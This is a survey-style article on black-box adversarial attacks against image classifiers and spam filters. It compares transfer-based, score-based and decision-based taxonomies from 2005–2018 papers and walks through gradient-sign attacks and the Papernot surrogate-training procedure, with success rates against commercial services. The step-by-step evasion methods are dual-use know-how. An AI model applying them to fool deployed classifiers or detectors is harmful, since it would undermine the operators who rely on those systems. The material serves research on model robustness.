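# Transfer-based, score-based and decision-based black-box attacks on machine learning models

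## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see of a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) show two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies the second as a yield sign. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a slightly different image that was hard to tell from the original by eye and that the network misclassified. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that attacks on spam filters came earlier. The US standards agency NIST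 (2025) classifies all of these attacks as "evasion", meaning that the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model and does not interfere with its training.

An attacker with white-box access has a complete copy of the model and can calculate which change to an input will fool it. Outsiders who attack a company's model usually have black-box access, which means they cannot see its internals and must work from the answers it returns or without any answers. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers sorted black-box attacks into transfer-based, score-based and decision-based ones, and disagreed about which of them matched real systems. The disagreement is largely about how much of a model's workings an attacker can see.

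### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes a long list of numbers as input and outputs a short one. The input list holds the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, with three values per pixel for a colour image (red, green and blue). Inception-v3, which several of the attack papers target, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *ZOO*).

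The network passes these values through its layers and arrives at one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A last step, softmax, turns the logits into something that behaves like a set of probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest output. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the logits of an image x, which gives:

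F(x) = softmax(Z(x))

C(x) = the class i for which F(x)ᵢ is largest

A toy classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox. For one photograph of a cat, its logits are 2.64, 1.61 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives about 14, 5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox, so the label is cat.

### How far an image may move

An untargeted attack on this photograph succeeds if the model assigns any label other than cat. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as fox, and fails if the result is dog. Targeted attacks are harder, and an untargeted attack can succeed by causing only a trivial error. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues note that a confusion between the two is easy to cause and fairly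 harmless. Making a model label a tiger cat as a bus, an example from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is harder and more serious.

"Slightly" needs a measure. Papers mostly use one of two norms, both computed from the list δ of changes to the input values:

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

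The L2 norm is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest single change, so a limit on it allows small changes to every pixel but no large change to any of them. Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the norm. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in both cases. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly. A success rate therefore means little without the norm and limit used.

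The most common L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. An ordinary network they examined labelled 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy at this limit was 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly both unaltered and under every change within the limit. Researchers can't test every change, so they run a set of strong attacks, usually AutoAttack, and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of those images. Defences have improved since 2013, but Salvatore and colleagues still judge networks to be far less robust than human vision.

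### The gradient, and what a white-box attacker does with it

Training a classifier requires a loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. The cat photograph, with a probability of 0.70 for cat, has a loss of −ln 0.70, or 0.357. If that probability fell to 0.69, the loss would rise to 0.371.

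To train a network, a developer computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each input value instead. These slopes form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. Slightly brightening a pixel raises the loss if its slope is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the slope is negative. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 268,203 slopes for an Inception-v3 image in a single backward pass, but it requires the network's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have.

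Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the shortest route from those slopes to an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and ε the L-infinity limit. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Suppose three pixels have slopes of 0.8, −0.1 and 2.0, and ε is 0.01. The attacker brightens the first and third by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01. If the slopes stayed constant over that distance, the loss would rise by 0.01 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 2.0) = 0.029. Each pixel changes by the full 0.01, however steep its slope, because the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately. The attacker then clips any value outside the range 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the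 step to reduce that loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small steps matter. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average magnitude of m, then a step of ε in the right direction at every input raises the sum by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though ε stays fixed. With 268,203 inputs and a step of 1/255, the sum moves by about 1,050 times the average weight magnitude, although no pixel has changed by more than one brightness level. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. In an experiment on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced it to 0%.

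Deep networks are not linear models, and researchers still dispute how much the linear argument explains adversarial examples, but the attack based on it worked. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shift of a quarter of the brightness range is noticeable, though people can still read the digits easily. Photographs needed a much smaller change. An ε of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classify a panda as a gibbon.

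The method is fast and crude. It treats the loss as a straight line leading away from x, and a higher loss does not guarantee a different label. Two slower attacks became the usual yardsticks:

- Projected gradient descent takes many small sign steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel that has strayed beyond ε back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from many random starting points and argued that no attack using only gradients would do much better.
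- The Carlini-Wagner attack does not fix the limit beforehand. It minimises the distance from the original plus a constant times a penalty, which stays positive until the target class's logit overtakes all the others, and so it looks for the smallest change that works.

Carlini and Wagner assumed complete access to the network and called this "conservative and realistic", arguing that an attacker without access could train a substitute model and attack that. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, call the white-box setting "clearly unrealistic" for an attacker who does not know the model's parameters. Which view is right depends on how much an attacker can do with less access.

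### One small change, five attackers

Suppose an attacker wants the model to label the cat photograph "dog" and alters the image very slightly. The cat score falls from 0.70 to 0.69, the dog score rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and the third score stays at 0.05. The label is still cat, but the gap between cat and dog has shrunk from 0.45 to 0.43. Whether the attacker can detect this progress depends on how much of the model they can see.

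| What the attacker has | Original photograph | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | cat 0.70, dog 0.25, fox 0.05, and a slope for every pixel | cat 0.69, dog 0.26, fox 0.05, and a new slope for every pixel |
| All scores | cat 0.70, dog 0.25, fox 0.05 | cat 0.69, dog 0.26, fox 0.05 |
| Top label and its score | cat 0.70 | cat 0.69 |
| Top label only | cat | cat |
| No queries | nothing | nothing |

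The attacker with gradients could use them to estimate the effect of the change, and of every other small change to the photograph, without trying any of them. The attacker with all the scores had to send the altered photograph to the model, which used one query and revealed the effect of that change only. But the scores did move, so this attacker could keep the change, try another and compare the results.

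Seeing only the top score hinders targeted attacks most. Suppose a change to the input lowers the cat score by 0.01 without raising the fox score. An attacker aiming for fox who sees all the scores can tell that the change did not help, and will discard it. An attacker who sees only the top score cannot distinguish it from a change that moved the 0.01 to fox. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "partial information" for the setting where a model returns scores for only its k most likely classes, and treats k = 1 as the extreme case.

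An attacker who cannot query the target at all, a setting Chen and colleagues call "no-box", must rely on a surrogate model, which is a classifier of the attacker's own. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradients, use them to build an adversarial example, and hope that the target makes the same mistake. This hope has some basis, because Szegedy and colleagues found that a fair share of adversarial examples made on one network also fooled another trained on entirely separate images.

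The attacker who sees only the label got "cat" both times, and Cheng and colleagues explain why this is a problem. An attacker without the weights can estimate a slope by subtracting the output before a small change from the output after it, then dividing by the size of the change. For the cat score, the result is negative, so the change helped. For the label, the result is zero, as it is for nearly every small change to this photograph, helpful or not. A loss computed from scores varies continuously with the pixels, while one computed from labels stays constant until the label changes, then jumps.

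Suppose the attacker keeps making changes like the first, each moving another 0.01 from cat to dog. After 22 changes the scores are 0.48 and 0.47, and the label is still cat. The 23rd makes them 0.47 and 0.48, and the label becomes dog. An attacker who sees the scores can see progress after every change, while one who sees only the label sees none until the 23rd. The label-only attacker is then much better placed than at the start, because cat and dog are almost tied and a small change can tip the label either way. That attacker can now begin to tell from single queries which changes help.

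## How papers from 2016 to 2018 defined "black-box"

A "black-box" attacker cannot see a model's internals, but researchers made different assumptions about what the attacker can see instead. Some gave the attacker a score for every class and unlimited queries, some allowed only labels, and some allowed no queries at all. Label-only attacks and attacks that use a stand-in model both go back to earlier work on spam filters and malware detectors.

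### Precursors, 2005 to 2013

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter while changing the message as little as possible. They thought it unrealistic to assume, as earlier researchers had, that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Their spammer can submit any message and learns only whether the filter flags it, which they call a "membership query". The spammer also starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it lets through, and knows which features of a message the filter uses.

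These yes-or-no answers are enough against a linear filter, which flags a message if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The spammer takes the flagged message and changes its features one at a time to match the harmless one. When the answer flips, the last feature changed must carry weight. The spammer adjusts that feature to find a message close to the filter's boundary, and from there changes each of the other features until the answer flips again. If the flip takes a change of 2 in one feature but only 1 in another, the second feature has twice the weight. The lowest-cost disguise then alters only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

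Lowd and Meek proved that this method gets as close as the spammer likes to the lowest possible cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When features are simply present or absent, as words are, working out whether a given feature matters at all can be NP-hard. The spammer can still find a message whose cost is at most twice the minimum, provided every change has the same cost.

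This method for continuous features reconstructs the filter's weights along the way. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) showed that an attacker can skip that step. It covers classifiers for which either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear filters are a special case. The number of queries needed to map the whole boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but finding one unflagged input that requires little change takes only polynomially many, if the size of the change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The algorithms rely on binary search. A query halfway between a flagged and an unflagged input halves the stretch where the boundary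 can lie, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold.

Nelson and colleagues gave a practical example of such access. A spammer can open a dummy account with a public email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. But they assumed that the attacker knows the features and the family of classifier, and can query any point in the feature space. They conceded that this may not hold in every real setting and said they wanted to study the worst case.

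Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later, used a surrogate for attackers who can't rely on answers from the target. They listed what an attacker might know: some or all of the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and feedback such as labels for chosen inputs. From this list they built two scenarios. With "perfect knowledge", the attacker has the trained model. With "limited knowledge", the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data.

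The limited-knowledge attacker collects similar data, for instance spam and legitimate email from another source, and trains a surrogate on it. If the attacker can query the target, they label this data with the target's answers instead of the true classes, so that the surrogate learns to imitate the target. Biggio and colleagues tried this approach on detectors of malicious PDF files. The approach was later hard to classify because it combines a surrogate with label queries.

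### Labels, no queries, or every score

Papernot and colleagues brought label queries to neural networks in 2016. The attacker submits inputs to the target and learns only its top label for each input. They called the target an "oracle", by analogy with cryptography, where an attacker may be able to submit inputs to a system and see its answers without seeing how it works.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" (Papernot et al.) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only the labels a model assigns, not its probabilities. The attacker also knows neither the network's architecture nor its training data, and uses the labels to train a surrogate. The paper argues that attackers have access to labels more often than to probabilities, though labels carry less information. It criticises an earlier attack on malware detectors for using probabilities, which a defender can hide.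 When Amazon's service returned probabilities in their own experiments, Papernot et al. discarded them and kept only the top label.

Later in 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, also used "black-box" for an attack that needs no answers from the target. They made adversarial images on downloaded networks that others had trained on ImageNet, and only then submitted the images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service. They did not know Clarifai's model, training data, training process or full set of labels, and the label set was quite different from ImageNet's.

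Liu and colleagues presented this as a stricter test than Papernot's, in which they said the attacker controlled the training and test sets. Papernot and colleagues did upload the standard handwritten digits to Amazon and Google and have those services train models on them. They counted the training data as unknown because the attack never used it, although its 100 starting images came from the test set of the same collection. The experimenters knew the training data but the attacker they simulated did not, so the two groups disagreed about whose knowledge determines whether an attack is black-box.

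Each attacker needs something the other does not. Liu's attacker never queries the target but needs good networks already trained on a large set of similar photographs. Papernot's attacker can start with only a handful of images but has to query the target to label the rest.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defined a black-box attacker more loosely, as one with "only partial information about the model's inner workings", which could cover many degrees of access. In the paper's experiments, however, the attacker computes changes to inputs on other networks and transfers them to the target. The paper calls such attackers "non-interactive".

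A few months later, Chen and colleagues wrote that everyone agrees on what a white-box attack is, but that the meaning of "black-box" varies with what the attacker can do. They used "no-box" for attacks without queries, where the attacker has only ordinary images and their class labels, and kept "black-box" for an attacker who can send the target any number of inputs and read its outputs. In their own attack, these outputs are confidence scores for every class. They called this setting practical and gave the example of a phone app that accepts any image and displays scores or a ranking.

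Even their own paper doesn't use "black-box" consistently. It cites the attack on Clarifai by Liu and colleagues as an example of an attack with query access, but Liu and colleagues had built their images without any queries. It also counts Papernot's work as part of the same practical setting, although that attacker sees labels but not scores.

The difference affects how to read a published result. Tramèr and colleagues reported that their training method gave models "strong robustness to black-box attacks". Suppose a company uses such a model to classify the cat photograph. In the setting Tramèr and colleagues tested, an attacker alters the photograph using a different network and then submits the finished image. Chen's attacker tries one change after another on the company's model and keeps those that lower the cat score. Both papers use "black-box" correctly by their own definitions,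 but a reader with Chen's definition in mind would take the reported robustness to cover Chen's attacker too. A test with transferred images can't establish that.

### The four classes of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge

In December 2017, Brendel and colleagues proposed to name attacks after the information they use:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to compute slopes. The fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack belong here.
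- Score-based attacks use the model's predicted scores, either probabilities or logits. Chen's attack is one of their examples.
- Transfer-based attacks use information about the training data to build a surrogate, and rely on its adversarial examples fooling the target.
- Decision-based attacks work directly on the target and use only its final decision, such as the top label of an image classifier or the sentence that a speech recogniser transcribes.

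Brendel and colleagues noted that other researchers often called gradient-based attacks "white-box" and score-based attacks "oracle" attacks. They avoided both names, explaining in a footnote that "oracle" does not specify what information an attack uses. The objection is fair, because the word has been used for systems that give different kinds of answers. Papernot's oracle returns the top label, the oracle in score-based attacks returns scores, and the "membership oracle" in Nelson and colleagues' work answers yes or no.

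Brendel and colleagues gave three reasons for treating decision-based attacks as a separate class. Real applications rarely expose scores, so attacks that don't need them apply more widely than score-based ones. Decision-based attacks are also simpler to apply than transfer-based ones and need much less knowledge, since they require neither the model's architecture nor its training data. Finally, they may better withstand common defences, including gradient masking, which hides or distorts the gradients that other attacks follow.

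Brendel and colleagues did not survey real applications to support their claim about them. Clarifai, the commercial service they attacked, returns scores for the classes it identifies, but their attack did not use these scores, just as Papernot and colleagues had not used Amazon's. Their comparison with transfer attacks holds for surrogates trained on data like the target's, but Papernot's surrogate needs no such data and learns only from the target's labels.

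"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks" calls Papernot's attack the most relevant prior work for its new class, but describes it as a variant of transfer. The paper objects that the attack worked on simple data such as handwritten digits, where examples of one class look much alike, and that no one had shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. That objection is about how well the attack performs. Papernot's attacker still sees only the labels the model outputs, and the attack falls outside the decision-based class only because the definition requires attacks to be "direct", even though the class is based on the information available to the attacker.

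Brendel and colleagues classified the earlier attacks of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues as decision-based but limited to linear or convex-inducing classifiers. They placed Biggio's attack between transfer-based and decision-based, because its surrogate can learn from the target's labels but the attacker still has to know what kind of data the target was trained on. They also counted a crude search along a random line away from the original image as decision-based, though it produces large and obvious changes.

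Their own attacker closely resembles the spammer in Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper. The attacker can see the model's decision for any input and starts with an altered input that already gets the desired wrong answer, however large the alteration. Lowd and Meek's spammer likewise started with one message on each side of the decision boundary. The main difference is that the target is now a deep network, and no one can assume its boundary is straight or convex.

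### Three restrictions on the black-box setting

Ilyas and colleagues took a different route in 2018. They kept "black-box" as the name for generous access, in which the attacker can send any input and receives a probability for every class. They then defined three settings that take something away:

- In the query-limited setting, the attacker has a query budget. The limit may come from time, if the model answers slowly, or from money, if each query costs something.
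- In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees only the k highest scores. These may be relative scores that don't add up to 1, as with Google's Cloud Vision service.
- In the label-only setting, the attacker sees the k most likely labels in order, without any scores. Their example is Google Photos, which tags a user's pictures without showing how confident it is.

For the cat photograph with k = 2, the partial-information setting gives 0.70 for cat and 0.25 for dog, and the label-only setting gives "cat, dog" in that order. With k = 1, the label-only setting gives only "cat", which is all a decision-based attacker sees. Ilyas and colleagues describe their label-only setting as a generalisation of Brendel's. A ranked list helps the attacker because it can show a target class rising from fifth place to second before it becomes the top label.

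The query limit restricts how many times an attacker can query the model, while the other two restrict what the model returns. An attacker can face the query limit together with either of them. Brendel's classes don't distinguish attacks by their number of queries, so an attack that needs a million labels and one that needs a thousand are both decision-based.

Ilyas and colleagues also switch between two meanings of "black-box", one based on the attacker's ability to query the model and the other on the attacker's lack of knowledge about it. They define the term as query access and cite Liu and colleagues among others who use it that way. Later they note that Liu's attack needs no queries, but say that its threat model matches their definition because the attacker knows nothing about the model, its training or its data.

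### Rival names, and what each attacker sees

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest that Google Brain organised, divided black-box attacks differently, by whether the attacker can probe, or query, the model. It called the two categories "black box with probing" and "black box without probing". It noted that the first has many variants, because the attacker may or may not know the architecture and may see either probabilities or just the top label. Without probing, the attacker has to make examples that fool most models. This division puts Chen's attack and Brendel's in the same category, because both send queries.

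The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) proposed three types of black-box attacker. A "non-adaptive" attacker knows the distribution of the training data and trains a local model on samples from it. An "adaptive" attacker chooses inputs and gets the target's labels for them, which the survey compares to a chosen-plaintext attack on a cipher. A "strict" attacker can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs, as in a known-plaintext attack. This last type covers someone eavesdropping on other people's queries, a case the other definitions overlook. But the survey describes training a local model as the black-box attacker's main objective, so attacks that work directly on the target's scores or labels do not clearly fit its scheme.

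The table shows what the attacker learns from the target while preparing an adversarial example. It leaves out the final submission, when even an attacker who made no queries finds out whether the example works.

| Work | What the target returns to the attacker | Name for the setting or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek | Flagged or not, for any input | Membership queries |
| Nelson and colleagues | Flagged or not, for any input | Membership queries |
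| Biggio and colleagues | Nothing, or labels for data the attacker has collected | Limited knowledge |
| Papernot and colleagues | Top label, for any input | Black-box |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | Black-box |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Nothing, in the transfer experiments | Black-box, non-interactive |
| Chen and colleagues | A score for every class, without a query limit | Black-box |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | No-box |
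| Brendel and colleagues | Final decision, for any input | Decision-based |
| Ilyas and colleagues | A probability for every class | Black-box |
| Ilyas and colleagues | A probability for every class, up to a query budget | Query-limited |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Scores for the top k classes | Partial-information |
| Ilyas and colleagues | The top k labels in order | Label-only |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Probabilities or the top label | Black box with probing |
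| Kurakin and colleagues | Nothing | Black box without probing |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Nothing | Non-adaptive black-box |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Labels for chosen inputs | Adaptive black-box |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Outputs for inputs the attacker didn't choose | Strict black-box |

Brendel's term "decision-based" caught on quickly. *Foolbox* (2017), which documents a software library that includes Brendel's attack, lists decision-based attacks under their own heading and defines them as needing neither gradients nor probabilities. *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes the entry that came second in the targeted-attack track of that year's Adversarial Vision Challenge, and calls the competition's setting "decision-based". More than 60 teams took part, and most of the winning attackers used transfer from large ensembles of surrogate models.

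## The case for transfer from a surrogate model

The main argument for surrogates is that the attacker needs few or no queries to the target. With a downloaded surrogate, the attacker sends the target only the finished image. Training a surrogate on the target's labels does take queries, but the attacker can then reuse it for any number of adversarial examples. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, call an attacker without query access the most realistic kind.

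The attack works only if the target repeats the surrogate's mistakes, so the case for surrogates is as strong as transfer is frequent.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

The label-only attack by Papernot and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Collect a small seed set of inputs of the kind the target handles. For handwritten digits, ten images of each digit will do.
2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate. The attacker knows that the target sorts images into classes, so a convolutional network, which runs the same small filters over every part of an image, is a natural choice.
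3. Send every image in the set to the target and record the labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set, and go back to step 3.
6. After several rounds, make adversarial examples on the surrogate and submit them to the target.

The fifth step is the original part. Papernot and colleagues had tried choosing new inputs with random noise, but surrogates trained that way failed to learn. They turned to the surrogate's own slopes:

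Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ { x + λ · sign(J(x)[O(x)]) for every x in Sₜ }

Sₜ is the set of images after t rounds, and O(x) is the target's label for image x. J(x) is the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of slopes with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. J(x)[O(x)] is the row for the target's label. The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments.

Suppose the target has labelled an image "3". The attacker calculates how the surrogate's score for "3" changes with each pixel, then brightens the pixels with positive slopes by 0.1 and darkens those with negative slopes by the same amount. The surrogate gives the new image a higher score for "3" than the old one. If the target labels it "8", the surrogate was wrong about that region, and the next round of training corrects it. The attacker therefore queries the target on images where the surrogate's output is changing quickly. The aim is to copy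 the target's decision boundaries, which doesn't require the surrogate to become a good classifier.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can use reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first σ rounds still double the set, but each later round makes new images from only κ randomly chosen old ones. With n seed images and ρ rounds, the number of queries falls from n · 2^ρ to n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). For 100 seeds, ten rounds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, that is 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

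A second refinement reverses the sign of λ every few rounds. Repeated steps in one direction eventually push pixels past black or white, and the attacker has to clip them. Papernot and colleagues thought this might explain why the reversal helped. After nine rounds, a surrogate trained without refinements matched a neural network target's labels on 78% of test digits. Reversing the sign raised this to 89%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 83% but required far fewer queries.

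Copying a target exactly takes many more queries than training a surrogate, because a surrogate only has to resemble the target. Papernot and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used 108,200 queries to recover all 2,225 parameters of a small network. Their own surrogates had over 100,000 parameters but needed only 2,000 queries.

### Results on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

The first commercial test was on MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks automatically on data its customers uploaded. Its digit classifier was about 95% accurate. Papernot and colleagues trained one surrogate from 150 standard test digits and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They then altered 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made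 with the second, even though the second surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly.

The attacks on Amazon and Google used logistic regression as the surrogate, a simple model that applies softmax to weighted sums of the pixels. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%. With 2,000 queries and both refinements, the rate for Google rose to 97.72%.

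These results are strong evidence that labels alone can be enough, but the tasks were easy for an attacker. Any wrong digit counted as a success. The success rates also include digits that the models would have misclassified anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two. A change of 0.3 is also large, nearly a third of the range from black to white. In a separate test on a target the researchers trained, 85% of examples transferred at a limit of 0.5, but only 22% at 0.25.

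Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a "limited impact", but their results varied widely. They trained nine surrogates against the same digit classifier, and at a perturbation limit of 0.4, between 43% and 76% of examples transferred. The best surrogate had the same architecture as the target, and the three worst had no convolutional layers. The other five had convolutional layers that differed from the target's in number or size, and they scored between 61% and 66%. An attacker can evidently get the number or size of the layers wrong, provided that the surrogate is the same general kind of network as the target.

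They also reported no strong correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and its success. Their evidence came from a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, where a surrogate with 60% accuracy did as well as or better than two with 71%. Across the nine surrogates for the digit classifier, however, accuracy and transfer have a correlation of about 0.88, although part of this must come from the convolutional layers, which help with both. According to *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), Wu and co-workers also reported in 2018 that transfer is higher from models with high test accuracy and a similar architecture.

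### Downloaded networks and ensembles

Experiments on digits and traffic signs had not shown whether transfer would work on photographs with a thousand possible labels. Liu and colleagues used five networks already trained on ImageNet, which were three versions of ResNet with different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, altered them using one network and tested the altered versions on the other four.

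For untargeted attacks, one surrogate was usually enough. The other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the images, depending on the pair. But the changes were large. Liu and colleagues measured them by root mean square deviation (RMSD), the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, and found an average of about 23 brightness levels out of 255. By comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 levels per pixel keeps the RMSD at 8 or below. Images with an RMSD below 2 fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

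Targeted attacks almost never transferred. A second network gave the attacker's chosen label to at most 4% of the images, and larger changes didn't help.

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image which fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another. They therefore attacked an ensemble, a group of surrogates whose probabilities they averaged. For a targeted attack with k surrogates, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

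−log(α₁F₁(x′)ₜ + α₂F₂(x′)ₜ + … + αₖFₖ(x′)ₜ) + λ · d(x, x′)

Fᵢ(x′)ₜ is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target label t, and the weights α add up to 1. The first term shrinks as the average probability of the target label rises. The second term, weighted by this λ, penalises distance from the original image x. Liu and colleagues weighted all the networks equally and set λ to zero, because the image stayed fairly close to the original after 100 optimiser steps even without the penalty.

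The formula favors a high average probability, which doesn't require all the surrogates to agree. If four surrogates give "fox" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the first term is 0.357, the same as if all four gave 0.7. An image can therefore score well even if one surrogate doesn't predict the label, and Liu and colleagues found that some images failed on networks inside the ensemble.

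They then held out each network in turn and attacked it using the other four. Almost every untargeted example transferred. The held-out network classified at most 6% of the images correctly, and the changes to the images were smaller than before, with an RMSD of about 17. The share of images given the attacker's chosen label rose from a few percent to 38%, 43% and 46% on the three ResNets, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, at an RMSD of about 30. The ensemble used against each ResNet included the other two ResNets, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were attacked without any similar network, so their lower figures are probably a better guide to a target of unknown design.

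Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones, and an experiment by Liu and colleagues helps explain why. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and mapped the labels that five networks gave the resulting images. The region where the label was correct had nearly the same outline in all five. Outside it, the networks disagreed, and far from the original image even the ResNets gave different labels. An untargeted attack only has to leave the shared region, while a targeted one has to reach an area with the target label. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels on this map, so most possible targets did not appear at all. Attacking an ensemble gave a better search direction. In a second map, the held-out network did have an area with the target label, centred in nearly the same place as in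 the four surrogates but much smaller.

Liu and colleagues also tested transfer on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model they had no access to. They submitted 100 targeted images made on VGG-16 and 100 made on an ensemble. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the ensemble images, and labels close to the intended one to 2% and 18% respectively. Closeness is a matter of judgement, because Clarifai had its own set of labels. For example, a photograph of rose hips altered to be classified as a stupa, a Buddhist monument, was labelled "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". An attacker could therefore usually make Clarifai mislabel an image without querying it first, but could get a label close to the intended one less than a fifth of the time.

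### Why the target repeats the surrogate's mistakes

Transfer also occurs between different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared five types of digit classifier: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image. They first measured transfer within each type by training five models of that type on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Every logistic regression model misclassified at least 94% of the adversarial examples made on any other, while the lowest rate between neural networks was 49%.

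Transfer between types was uneven. The decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on which model they came from. The neural network was the most resistant, with rates from 0.8% to 38%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because examples made on the decision tree changed the image about a tenth as much as the others. The researchers eventually found documentation stating that Amazon's service used logistic regression, the type most vulnerable to examples from other models of the same type, so the 96.19% result against Amazon is weak evidence about deep networks.

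One explanation for transfer is that the surrogate's gradients tend to have the same signs as the target's. If the signs matched at every pixel, the fast gradient sign method would make the same change to an image on both models. Papernot and colleagues tested nine surrogates and, for each, rejected the hypothesis that its gradient signs were independent of the target's, with p-values below 0.00001. Agreement was greatest near the centre of the image, where the digits are, and increased as the surrogate's training progressed.

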